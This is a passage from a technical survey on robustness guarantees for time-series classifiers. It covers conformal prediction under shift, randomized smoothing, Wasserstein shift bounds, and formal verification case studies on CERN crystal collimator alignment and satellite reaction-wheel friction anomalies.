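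The 80% is an average over new series and possible calibration sets, so coverage could be 100% for four people out of five and zero for the fifth. Coverage also varies by chance from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for sets of nine series and 1.3 points for sets of a thousand. A small archive may also have too few series for a low α. If α is 1% and the calibration set has fewer than 99 series, no score ranks high enough, and the prediction set must contain every class.

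Chen, Ren and Cheng (2024) point out in *Conformalized Time Series with Semantic Features* that time-series data violate exchangeability. They study time-series prediction, where past readings serve as calibration data and their order matters. When whole series are classified, the order of readings within each series does not violate exchangeability, but the source of the series can. A thousand windows cut from the recordings of five people are not exchangeable with a window from a sixth person, and they contain evidence from only five people about how much people differ.

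A shift breaks the assumption. If a new device adds 0.2 to the true label's score on every series, a label that would have scored 0.45 now scores 0.65 and drops out of the set. In the example, coverage falls from 80% to roughly two thirds, and the sets don't show that it has fallen. Conformal scores can help detect such a change because, if nothing has shifted, a new score exceeds all n calibration scores with probability at most 1/(n + 1). But this requires a score that can be computed without the true label, such as the distance to the nearest training series.

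### Keeping the coverage when the input changes

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) combines conformal prediction with randomized smoothing so that coverage holds under any perturbation of the new input up to ε in l2 norm. It uses scores that change only slowly with the input, then allows for the largest change in score that such a perturbation could cause.

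The method replaces each score with a smoothed score based on the original score's average over many noisy copies of the series. If this average is s on the clean series, it is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + ε/σ) on the perturbed one, by the same worst-case argument that gives Cohen and colleagues' radius. Raising the threshold to allow for this increase therefore ensures that the set for the perturbed series contains the true label whenever the set for the clean series would have contained it.

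If the threshold for averaged scores is 0.62 and σ = 0.4, a class needs an average probability of at least 0.38 to enter the set. For ε = 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.79 and the required probability falls to 0.21, so the series with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 now gets two labels. For ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.94 and a probability of 0.06 is enough. More robustness therefore means larger sets, and on a dataset with only three classes, the sets soon contain all of them.

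*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* proves its guarantee for the exact average over the noise. In practice, that average has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, and *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) observes that the proof then fails. It also observes that the method's prediction sets are much larger than ordinary conformal sets. A valid version has to allow for sampling error, as ordinary smoothing does with its Clopper–Pearson limit.

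Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski later derived tighter bounds on the scores to shrink the sets, in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. They also cover perturbed calibration data, including false labels, which matters for sensor data if people mislabel the calibration series. The bounds can come from smoothing or from a verifier, according to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025). A verifier needs only one run per input, but it certifies much smaller perturbations.

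These methods all assume that the new series is a slightly changed version of one that would have been exchangeable with the calibration set. This is true of a tilted sensor on a familiar group of people, but not of a new group whose movements differ by more than ε. If the smoothing randomizes the angle instead of the readings, the same correction applies to the tilt. For tilts of up to 5 degrees and σ = 10 degrees, ε/σ is again 0.5, so the threshold rises from 0.62 to 0.79.

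### The automotive classifier

Franco and colleagues smooth a classifier over transformations and then calibrate the result with conformal prediction, a combination they call conformalized randomized smoothing. They compared smoothed classifiers with standard conformal predictors on several types of time-series perturbation, each at several strengths. The smoothed classifiers were more robust throughout and kept a high accuracy.

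This comparison measures accuracy under the tested perturbations and does not establish a guarantee. One classifier can do better than the other under every perturbation tested and still have no useful bound, or have a valid bound much lower than its measured accuracy. The whole gain can be attributed to smoothing only if both predictors use networks trained on the same transformed data, because training on tilted or noisy series usually helps even without a vote.

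Franco and colleagues also bound the classifier's performance in new domains, using configuration shifts in the training data to calibrate how well it generalises. In a car, a configuration could be a particular sensor mounting or engine variant. This bound is the only part of the method that addresses shifts where there is no original input to compare against, and it requires a separate assumption.

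A simple version of such a bound assumes that a new configuration is exchangeable with the ones already tested. Under this assumption, if a classifier is trained on some configurations and tested on nine others, the chance that its accuracy on a tenth is lower than on all nine is at most one in ten. Reducing this risk to 5% takes 19 test configurations, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. More recordings from each configuration make the individual accuracies more precise but do not change these numbers. A configuration that differs in kind from the others, such as the first electric model after a series of petrol cars, is not exchangeable with them.

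Franco and colleagues present the method as a possible component of assurance arguments for AI systems. Its main weakness in that role is that the smoothing guarantee covers only the perturbations someone thought to include. Results from one automotive classifier are also not enough to show how well the method would work on heartbeat or human movement data.

### Accuracy when the whole population moves

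Kumar and colleagues bound a classifier's accuracy directly, without prediction sets. They measure the size of a shift, ε, as the Wasserstein distance between the old and new populations of inputs. This is the smallest average distance between partners that can be achieved by pairing every old input with a new one. The Wasserstein smoothing of single series used the same idea to compare two series. Because ε is an average, some inputs may change a great deal and others not at all.

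The classifier adds one random draw of noise to each input and labels the result, with no vote. Its accuracy on the new population can differ from its accuracy on the old one by at most

ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2·σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

ψ(d) is the largest possible difference between the distributions of noisy copies of two inputs at distance d, so their chances of being labeled correctly differ by at most ψ(d). Because ψ flattens as d grows, the average of ψ(d) over all pairs is at most ψ of the average distance. The table gives the guaranteed accuracy for a classifier that correctly labels 90% of noisy inputs from the old population.

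| Average change ε, as a multiple of σ | Largest loss in points | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 86.0% |
| 0.25 | 9.9 | 80.1% |
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 70.3% |
| 1 | 38.3 | 51.7% |
| 2 | 68.3 | 21.7% |

The distance can also be measured in a parameter such as an angle. If wearers tilt an accelerometer by 2.5 degrees on average and σ is 10 degrees, the loss is at most 9.9 points, even if a few wearers tilt it much more.

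Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images under changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, and under adversarial attacks. One certificate for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds and 100,000 samples, roughly as many as ordinary smoothing uses for a single image. For colour shifts, a variant that picks one colour channel at random guarantees 87.1% accuracy however large the shift, because scaling a channel no longer makes any difference. A time-series classifier could get the same kind of guarantee by rotating every input about an axis by a uniformly random angle, so that no tilt about that axis could change its accuracy. But it could no longer distinguish lying from standing if the direction of gravity is the only sign of the difference.

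Dong and colleagues' results on CBF allow a rough calculation for time series. At σ = 0.4, the votes of their single InceptionTime network are so nearly unanimous that at least about 98% of all noisy copies must get the correct label. For an average l2 change of 0.1, Kumar and colleagues' theorem then guarantees an accuracy of about 88%. The ordinary certificates give a similar figure, because changing the label of most series takes an l2 change of at least about 0.98, so an average change of 0.1 is enough for at most about one series in ten. Both guarantees are valid but cover only small changes. An offset of only 0.05 standard deviations on all 128 readings has an l2 size of 0.57, and the theorem then allows accuracy to fall by 52 points.

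An l2 bound is impractical when the shift is to new people. If recordings from the old and new groups are typically 20 apart in l2 distance, limiting the loss to ten percentage points would require noise with σ of about 80 on series with a standard deviation of 1.

The theorem also requires both members of a pair to have the same label; otherwise the distance between them counts as infinite. If 5% of beats are premature in the old population and 8% in the new one, no pairing can match all the labels. The distance between the populations is then infinite and the guarantee no longer applies, even though the individual beats may look exactly as before. Class frequencies often change in medicine, so a hospital would have to certify each class separately and then reweight the results.

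Small test sets weaken the guarantee further because the old accuracy is an estimate. If a classifier labels 312 of 390 Cricket series correctly under noise, its accuracy is 80%, but the 99.9% lower confidence limit is about 73%. Drawing new noise for the same 390 series narrows the interval for accuracy on those series but does not narrow it for the population.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated shifts, such as those in weather patterns, user preferences and facial expressions. A change of wearer seems to be a shift of this kind.

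### Splits by person and benchmarks for shift

When a shift has no usable bound, the alternative is to measure accuracy on data that have actually shifted. An archive's split can provide such data if it keeps the sources apart, as the default EthanolLevel split does by putting different whisky bottles in the training and test sets. But a random split of activity data can put one window of a person's walk in the training set and a neighbouring window in the test set.

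Splitting by person also reduces the amount of evidence. Suppose 390 test series come from ten people, 39 from each, and two series from the same person have a correlation of 0.2 in whether the classifier labels them correctly. The test set then provides about as much evidence as 45 independent series, and the standard error at 50% accuracy is 7.4 percentage points instead of 2.5. Certified accuracy at any fixed radius has the same problem. Reporting certified accuracy for each person would at least show whether one or two people account for most of the failures.

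*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) collects ten benchmarks designed to test such shifts, from sources including videos, brain recordings and smart-device signals, because research on this kind of generalisation had mostly used static images. It adapts existing algorithms for generalising to new domains to work on time series, and compares them with ordinary training. Both left much room for improvement. These algorithms aim to raise accuracy in a new domain but do not prove a lower bound on it.

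Researchers could test certified classifiers on the same benchmarks without new theory. Smoothing would give a radius for each series in the unseen domain, and researchers could use the known labels to count how many of those radii belong to correct predictions. If certified accuracy fell much more than ordinary accuracy between the old domain and the new one, the classifier would be closer to its decision boundaries on unfamiliar people or devices, even where its predictions were still correct.

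## Formal verification on sensor data: two case studies

Smoothing over a tilt angle is efficient because a single number describes how every reading changes. Formal verification can benefit in the same way when engineers know that a sensor may drift or pick up an offset, because the verifier then only has to check the series that such disturbances can produce, rather than every series in a ball. Two recent studies began with disturbances that engineers had identified, one at a particle accelerator and one for satellites. Only the satellite study produced proofs, which cover two small networks inside a larger program.

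### Perturbation sets with few parameters

Suppose a sensor may add an unknown offset of up to A to every reading, plus a drift that grows in a straight line and reaches at most B at the end. For a series x, the possible inputs form the set

S(x) = { x + a·u + b·v : |a| ≤ A, |b| ≤ B },

where every entry of u is 1 and the entries of v rise evenly from 0 to 1. A proof has to show that the class predicted for x keeps the highest score for all a and b in these ranges. The set has two dimensions whether the series has 60 readings or 6,000, while an l2 ball has one dimension per reading.

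The formula can become an extra linear layer in front of the network. This layer takes a and b as inputs and outputs the disturbed series, so the verifier handles a network with only two inputs. A change of gain works the same way, with x in place of u. A tilted accelerometer's readings are linear in the sine and cosine of the tilt angle, though not in the angle itself, so a small rectangle of sine and cosine values covers every tilt of up to 10 degrees.

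A small set of perturbations can also give tighter bounds. For example, if a unit subtracts each reading from the next, an offset cancels out, and a drift of 0.1 over 200 readings changes the result by only 0.0005. If the verifier lets each reading vary separately by 0.1, it has to allow for a change of 0.2, because one reading might rise while its neighbour falls. To get the tighter bound, it must carry the offset and drift through the layers as symbols, as the star sets of Pal and colleagues do. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the rectangle of possible offsets and drifts into pieces and check each one. With ten pieces per parameter, this takes 100 checks for two parameters, but would take 10²⁰⁰ for 200 independent readings.

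Random noise does not simplify in this way because every reading has its own error, even though the noise level is a single number. Pal and colleagues write each disturbance as a sum of noise vectors with bounded coefficients. Their battery data has 5 features and 30 time steps, so noise in one feature at one step needs one coefficient, and noise in all features at all steps needs 150. Their engine data has 17 features, so noise in all features at all steps needs 510. They left this case out because it took too long.

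### Crystal alignment at the Large Hadron Collider

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that CERN uses at its Large Hadron Collider. Particles that stray from the beam can damage the accelerator or heat a magnet until it stops superconducting. A bent crystal steers them into an absorber, an effect called channeling, but only when the crystal is at the right angle. To find that angle, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record beam losses. When channeling occurs, losses near the crystal usually fall and losses at the absorber show a sharp peak.

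The network labels a sliding window of this two-channel series as "channeling", "no channeling" or "partial well". A partial well is a weaker, unwanted effect that occurs at other angles. A false "channeling" label could end the scan at a poor angle, and a missed one means scanning again. Ricci and colleagues, who built the network, used 1,689 expert-labelled windows from hundreds of scans. The program z-normalises each channel of a window and left-pads the window with zeros to 630 time steps. Two convolutional layers, an average over time and a linear layer then produce the three class scores. The network labels 93.9% of the 296 test windows correctly.

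Fluctuations of the beam affect both monitors, while electronic noise affects each one separately. Fink and colleagues therefore write the change in channel c at time t as

δ(t, c) = s(c) · (0.10·m(t) + 0.02·n(t, c)),

where s(c) is the channel's standard deviation in the window, m is the shared part and n is the separate part. All values of m and n lie between −1 and 1. The limits of 0.10 and 0.02 come from the noise in ordinary monitor recordings.

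This formula has three free numbers for every two readings, so it restricts the shape of a disturbance without reducing the number of dimensions. Each reading can change by at most 0.12 standard deviations, and the changes in the two channels can differ by at most 0.04 standard deviations. The second condition rules out 69% of the combinations that a plain limit of 0.12 per reading would allow. The permitted changes can still reach an l2 norm of 4.3 in a window of 630 time steps, which is large compared with most l2 certificates. Smoothing would need σ of at least 1.7 to certify that radius with 1,000 noisy copies, even with a unanimous vote.

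#### Why the study used attacks

Fink and colleagues did not formally verify the network, because z-normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation from the disturbed window. A verifier would therefore have to bound a variance, a square root and a division, and each tool needs its own rules for these operations.

There is a simple bound on the normalised values. If no reading changes by more than 0.12 standard deviations, the mean moves by at most 0.12 and the standard deviation stays between 0.88 and 1.12 times its old value. A peak 3 standard deviations above the mean then lies between 2.46 and 3.68 after normalisation. This range is valid but five times as wide as the disturbance, and it is widest at the peaks that mark channeling. The network's size is another obstacle, since at full length it has about 262,000 ReLU units, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues put the limit of exact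 methods at 100,000 activations.

Fink and colleagues instead searched for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, using the software libraries Foolbox and ART. To keep the search realistic, they put the noise formula, the normalisation and the padding in front of the network as an extra layer. They report robust accuracy, the share of test windows for which the attack finds no permitted change that alters the label. This is only an upper limit on the true share, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

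They also ran attacks that left out parts of the real system, then checked each result in the full pipeline. The table shows robust accuracy before and after this check.

| What the attack assumed | Library | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Full model | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation stay fixed | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
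| The added zeros can change | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Plain limit on the normalised window, with corrections | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Plain limit on the normalised window, no corrections | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

With the same settings, Foolbox found counterexamples for 61 windows and ART for 48, so ART missed at least 13. The attack alters the added zeros, which the real program never does, so the network looks too fragile before the check. After the check, it looks too robust, because the attack was searching among impossible changes and found few real ones.

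The last two rows call for some caution because the check, as Fink and colleagues describe it, covers the padding and the size of the change in each channel, but not the link between the channels. Some of the counterexamples behind the 66.9% may therefore be disturbances that are impossible under their noise formula. This would explain how a cruder attack found 37 more counterexamples than the full model did.

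Fine-tuning the network on adversarial examples improved its robust accuracy. The table gives the results for three noise limits (shared part plus separate part).

| Network | No disturbance | 0.05 + 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.02 | 0.20 + 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 94.3% | 91.9% | 86.2% | 57.8% |

The gain is one test window without any disturbance and 55 at the highest limit. However, training and testing both used projected gradient descent, so a different kind of attack might show a smaller improvement.

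### Windows that share readings

In a sensor stream, each new window drops the oldest reading, adds a new one and keeps the rest. An attacker cannot take back a false reading once it is sent, so it stays in every window until it drops out. Sensor noise is constrained in the same way, since each reading has one error, which is the same in every window that contains it. Photographs have no such constraint, because an attacker can alter each one independently.

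Fink and colleagues call a run of misclassified windows an adversarial sequence if the windows agree on all the readings they share. An altered window is extendable if some permitted change to the next reading causes the next window to be misclassified too. If no such change exists, the sequence ends there.

As a small example of how this becomes a robustness question, suppose a window holds three readings and the classifier outputs "channeling" when their sum is above 6. The true readings are 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2.1, so the three clean windows have sums of 7, 7 and 7.1 and are all labeled "channeling". The attacker may change each reading by up to 0.4.

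| Window | Readings already sent | Permitted new reading | Possible sums | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | three readings, each lowered by 0.4 | 5.8 | Misclassified |
| 2 | 1.6 and 2.6 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 5.8 to 6.6 | Extendable; the attacker sends 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.6 and 1.75 | 1.7 to 2.5 | 6.05 to 6.85 | Not extendable |

In the third window, only the newest reading can still vary. To prove that the sequence ends, a verifier has to show that every value of this reading from 1.7 to 2.5 gives the label "channeling". This is an ordinary local robustness property of the third window, with two of its readings fixed. The verifier should compare against the label of the clean third window, because the altered readings may already have changed the classifier's output.

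The proof depends on what the attacker sent earlier. If the second new reading had been 1.6 instead of 1.75, the third sum could have been as low as 5.9, and the sequence would have continued. A certificate for the third window with all three readings free to vary would be stronger, because it would rule out every adversarial sequence through that window, whatever the attacker sent earlier.

Fink and colleagues note that general robustness verification is NP-complete, and therefore study sequences that a particular attack cannot extend. Their reduction shows that a robustness verifier can decide whether the attack can extend a sequence, but not that deciding this is as hard as verification in general. For the crystal classifier, only two values can vary at each step, one per monitor. The z-normalisation is still an obstacle, because one new reading changes every normalised value in the window.

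The demonstration uses a single recorded scan. One disturbance within the usual limits changed the label from "channeling" to "partial well" in the targeted region, windows 190 to 205. The class probabilities changed smoothly, so an operator watching the curve would not have seen an obvious jump. The demonstration shows that such sequences exist in real data, but does not establish how common they are.

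### Friction anomalies in satellite reaction wheels

A reaction wheel is a motor-driven disc that turns a satellite by spinning faster or slower. Changes in its bearing friction often come before a failure. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) verifies part of a program that looks for such changes in series of spin rate and friction torque. Each series covers a few hours and comes from a detailed simulator built by the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, according to *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025).

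The program models friction torque as a dry part, which always opposes the motion, plus a viscous part proportional to the spin rate, plus noise. It distinguishes normal operation from four anomalies, each with three levels of urgency. Anomaly A raises the dry friction and B raises the viscous friction. C and D are patterns of jumps in the dry friction. In C, the friction jumps up and then back down by about the same amount. The labelled data contain 2,000 normal series, 683 with anomaly A, 871 with B, 792 with C and 875 with D.

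The program detects A and B with simple thresholds. To detect C and D, it first finds when the dry friction jumps. It collects the sizes of the jumps in two histograms, one for each anomaly, and passes each to its own network. Each network has one hidden layer of ten ReLU units and four outputs, one for no anomaly and one for each of the three urgency levels.

#### From a disturbed series to a box of histograms

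Longuet and colleagues chose six kinds of disturbance with the help of domain experts. Marabou, the verifier they used, cannot analyse the Python code that turns a series into histograms, so they estimated the effect of each disturbance by sampling.

1. Take a correctly classified series and disturb it ten times at a given strength.
2. Compute the histogram of each disturbed copy.
3. Record the lowest and highest value in each bin. These limits define a box of histograms, which the study calls an envelope.
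4. Ask Marabou, for each of the other three classes, whether any histogram in the box would get that class. If the answer is no all three times, the network is proved robust on the box.

Marabou always returns a definite answer here, because a network with ten ReLU units has at most 1,024 combinations of active and inactive units. Each query has only 13 constraints on 60 variables.

The proof is deterministic and covers every histogram in the box, but the disturbance can produce histograms outside it, as Longuet and colleagues acknowledge. If the ten copies are independent and differ in a given bin, an eleventh copy has a 2 in 11 (18%) chance of falling outside the recorded range for that bin. They found that using 100 copies widened the box by only about 2% and took nine times as much computation, so most of the missed histograms probably lie close to its edge. Guaranteeing robustness to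 the disturbance itself would still require a bound on the histograms the code can produce.

The box also contains histograms that no disturbed series could produce, so a counterexample may be spurious. The bins of the histogram for D hold relative frequencies, which should add up to one, but the box allows all of them to be at their upper limits at once. In one case, Marabou found a histogram classified as C2 in the box around a C1 series disturbed by Gaussian noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude. Marabou accepts linear constraints, so requiring the bins for D to add up to one would remove some spurious counterexamples with little extra work.

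#### Results for six disturbances

The study tested correctly classified series with anomalies C and D, plus 300 series without C and 300 without D. Disturbance strengths started at 0.001 and rose until amplitude scaling changed the signal by 10%, or until noise or drift had a root mean square of 1.8% of the signal's. For missing data, the range was 0.1% to 50% of the readings.

Longuet and colleagues plot curves of the share of series proved robust for each class and strength, but give no table of values.

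| Disturbance | Keeping the exact class | Detecting the anomaly at any urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Most robust of the three kinds of noise | Also the most robust |
| Gaussian noise | Less robust than with uniform noise | Missed anomalies become likely when the noise is strong |
| Poisson noise | Least robust of the three | Risk of a missed anomaly reaches 100% when the noise is strong |
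| Linear drift | Little change over the tested range | Fairly stable |
| Missing data, 0.1% to 50% | Little change for most classes | Fairly stable |
| Amplitude scaling | Strong effect above 2% | Fairly robust, but errors are mostly missed anomalies |

The result for amplitude scaling makes sense because the histograms sort jumps by size, and more urgent cases of C tend to have larger jumps. Scaling the signal moves jumps into other bins, which changes the urgency level. Some of these changes may be correct, since a wheel whose friction really jumps by 10% more may need attention sooner.

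The result for missing data is more surprising, because l2 certificates work poorly on data with gaps. The program estimates friction over long stretches between jumps, so many scattered readings can be missing while the jumps remain visible. Removing single readings at random does not test the loss of a whole stretch, which could hide a jump.

All of these shares exclude series that the program misclassifies without any disturbance. It labels only 79.7% of D2 series correctly, so if 80% of those were proved robust, the certified accuracy for D2 would be about 64%.

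#### Regions where the class is certain

For anomaly C, Longuet and colleagues also proved results that do not depend on a particular series. They defined a region of histograms by setting upper limits on the bins and a range for the sum of the bin values, each multiplied by its bin's position. They then used Marabou to prove that every histogram in the region gets the same class.

This worked for three of the four classes of C. The region for C3 contains all the C3 histograms in the data, while the region for C1 leaves out 11% of the C1 histograms. The region for "no C" leaves out 1.3% of its histograms and also needs limits on the averages of neighbouring bins. The researchers found no such region for C2 or for any class of D. The regions are useful in the safety case for a satellite because they let engineers state before launch which inputs are sure to get which label. For a single histogram,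 running the network once gives the same information.

Other researchers can reuse the method but cannot check the figures, because the data and the program are confidential. The classifier is far smaller than the networks in the UCR experiments, so the success of an exact verifier here is weak evidence that one would work on InceptionTime.

### Average accuracy over a stream

Neither case gives a guarantee for a whole stream of predictions. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) derives one by adding noise. The classifier takes the latest w items of a stream, each a single reading or a block of readings. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each item and makes one prediction, without a vote. The attacker's budget ε limits the average l2 change per item over the whole stream, so the attacker can leave most items unchanged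 and concentrate the changes at important moments.

The average accuracy then falls by at most

w · ψ(ε).

The function ψ bounds the loss of accuracy when a whole population shifts. The factor w is new and is needed because each item appears in at most w windows, so it can affect at most w predictions. The rest of the proof averages over the items of the stream, just as the earlier proof averaged over pairs of inputs, and the length of the stream cancels out. The table gives the largest possible loss in percentage points.

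| Average change ε | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 4.0 | 8.0 | 19.9 | 39.9 |
| 0.25σ | 9.9 | 19.9 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.5σ | 19.7 | 39.5 | 98.7 | no guarantee |
| 1σ | 38.3 | 76.6 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The bound can be improved for Gaussian noise, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that it is tight. The noise on all the items in a window forms a single Gaussian, whose l2 shift is at most the sum of the items' shifts. The same averaging argument then bounds the loss by ψ(w·ε). For w = 10 and ε = 0.25σ, this reduces the largest loss from 99.5 to 78.9 points.

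The bound also holds for an attacker who can alter the same reading differently in each window, if ε is the average over all these altered copies. Requiring windows to agree on shared readings therefore does not improve this bound, although it makes real attacks harder.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with w = 2. UCI HAR contains accelerometer and gyroscope readings for six activities, such as walking and sitting. Each item is a five-second block of 250 readings in six channels. Speech Commands contains spoken words. The study used the digits zero to nine, joined into longer recordings with background noise. Each item is a quarter of a second of sound, or 4,000 values. On both datasets, the smoothed classifiers performed better under attack than guaranteed.

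The noise on UCI HAR is very strong, with σ ranging from 4 to 10 while the signals have a standard deviation of 1. With σ = 4, an average l2 change of 1 per item can lower accuracy by at most 19.9 percentage points. Spread evenly, an l2 change of 1 shifts each value by only 0.026 standard deviations. The drop is from the accuracy under noise, which may already be lower than the accuracy on clean data.

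Smaller windows give better guarantees, but what counts as an item matters as much. If each time step of the crystal classifier's input were an item, w would be 630, and the original bound would become useless at an average change of 0.004σ. Using larger blocks as items reduces w, but the classifier can then predict only after a whole block has arrived.

### Recurrent networks and long series

The networks in both case studies pass their input through a few layers, regardless of the length of the series. A recurrent network updates a hidden state at each time step and uses the result in the next. If a verifier replaces the exact range of that state with a slightly wider one, the excess carries forward, and each later step can enlarge it. If the excess grew by 10% per step, it would be 117 times as large after 50 steps. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020)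 accordingly reports smaller certified limits for changes to early inputs than for changes to late ones.

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) reduces the excess by splitting the range of selected hidden units in two and verifying each half. The method selects the units that contribute most to the predicted class's score and starts with those at early time steps, so that every later step benefits. It helps less as sequences get longer. On CIFAR-10 images presented as sequences, for a network with 64 tanh units, it succeeded on 30 of 50 previously failed proofs at 8 time steps, 15 at 12, 11 at 24 and 4 at 32. The experiments used only the first 50 samples of each dataset and no sensor data.

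Longer sequences loosen certified bounds less if the effect of early inputs on the network fades over time. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) tested sequences of 1 to 100 steps on a network whose training enforced stable dynamics. For one-step sequences, the certified bound on the network's sensitivity was less than 1% above the largest measured value. The gap grew with sequence length but levelled off at roughly 30%.
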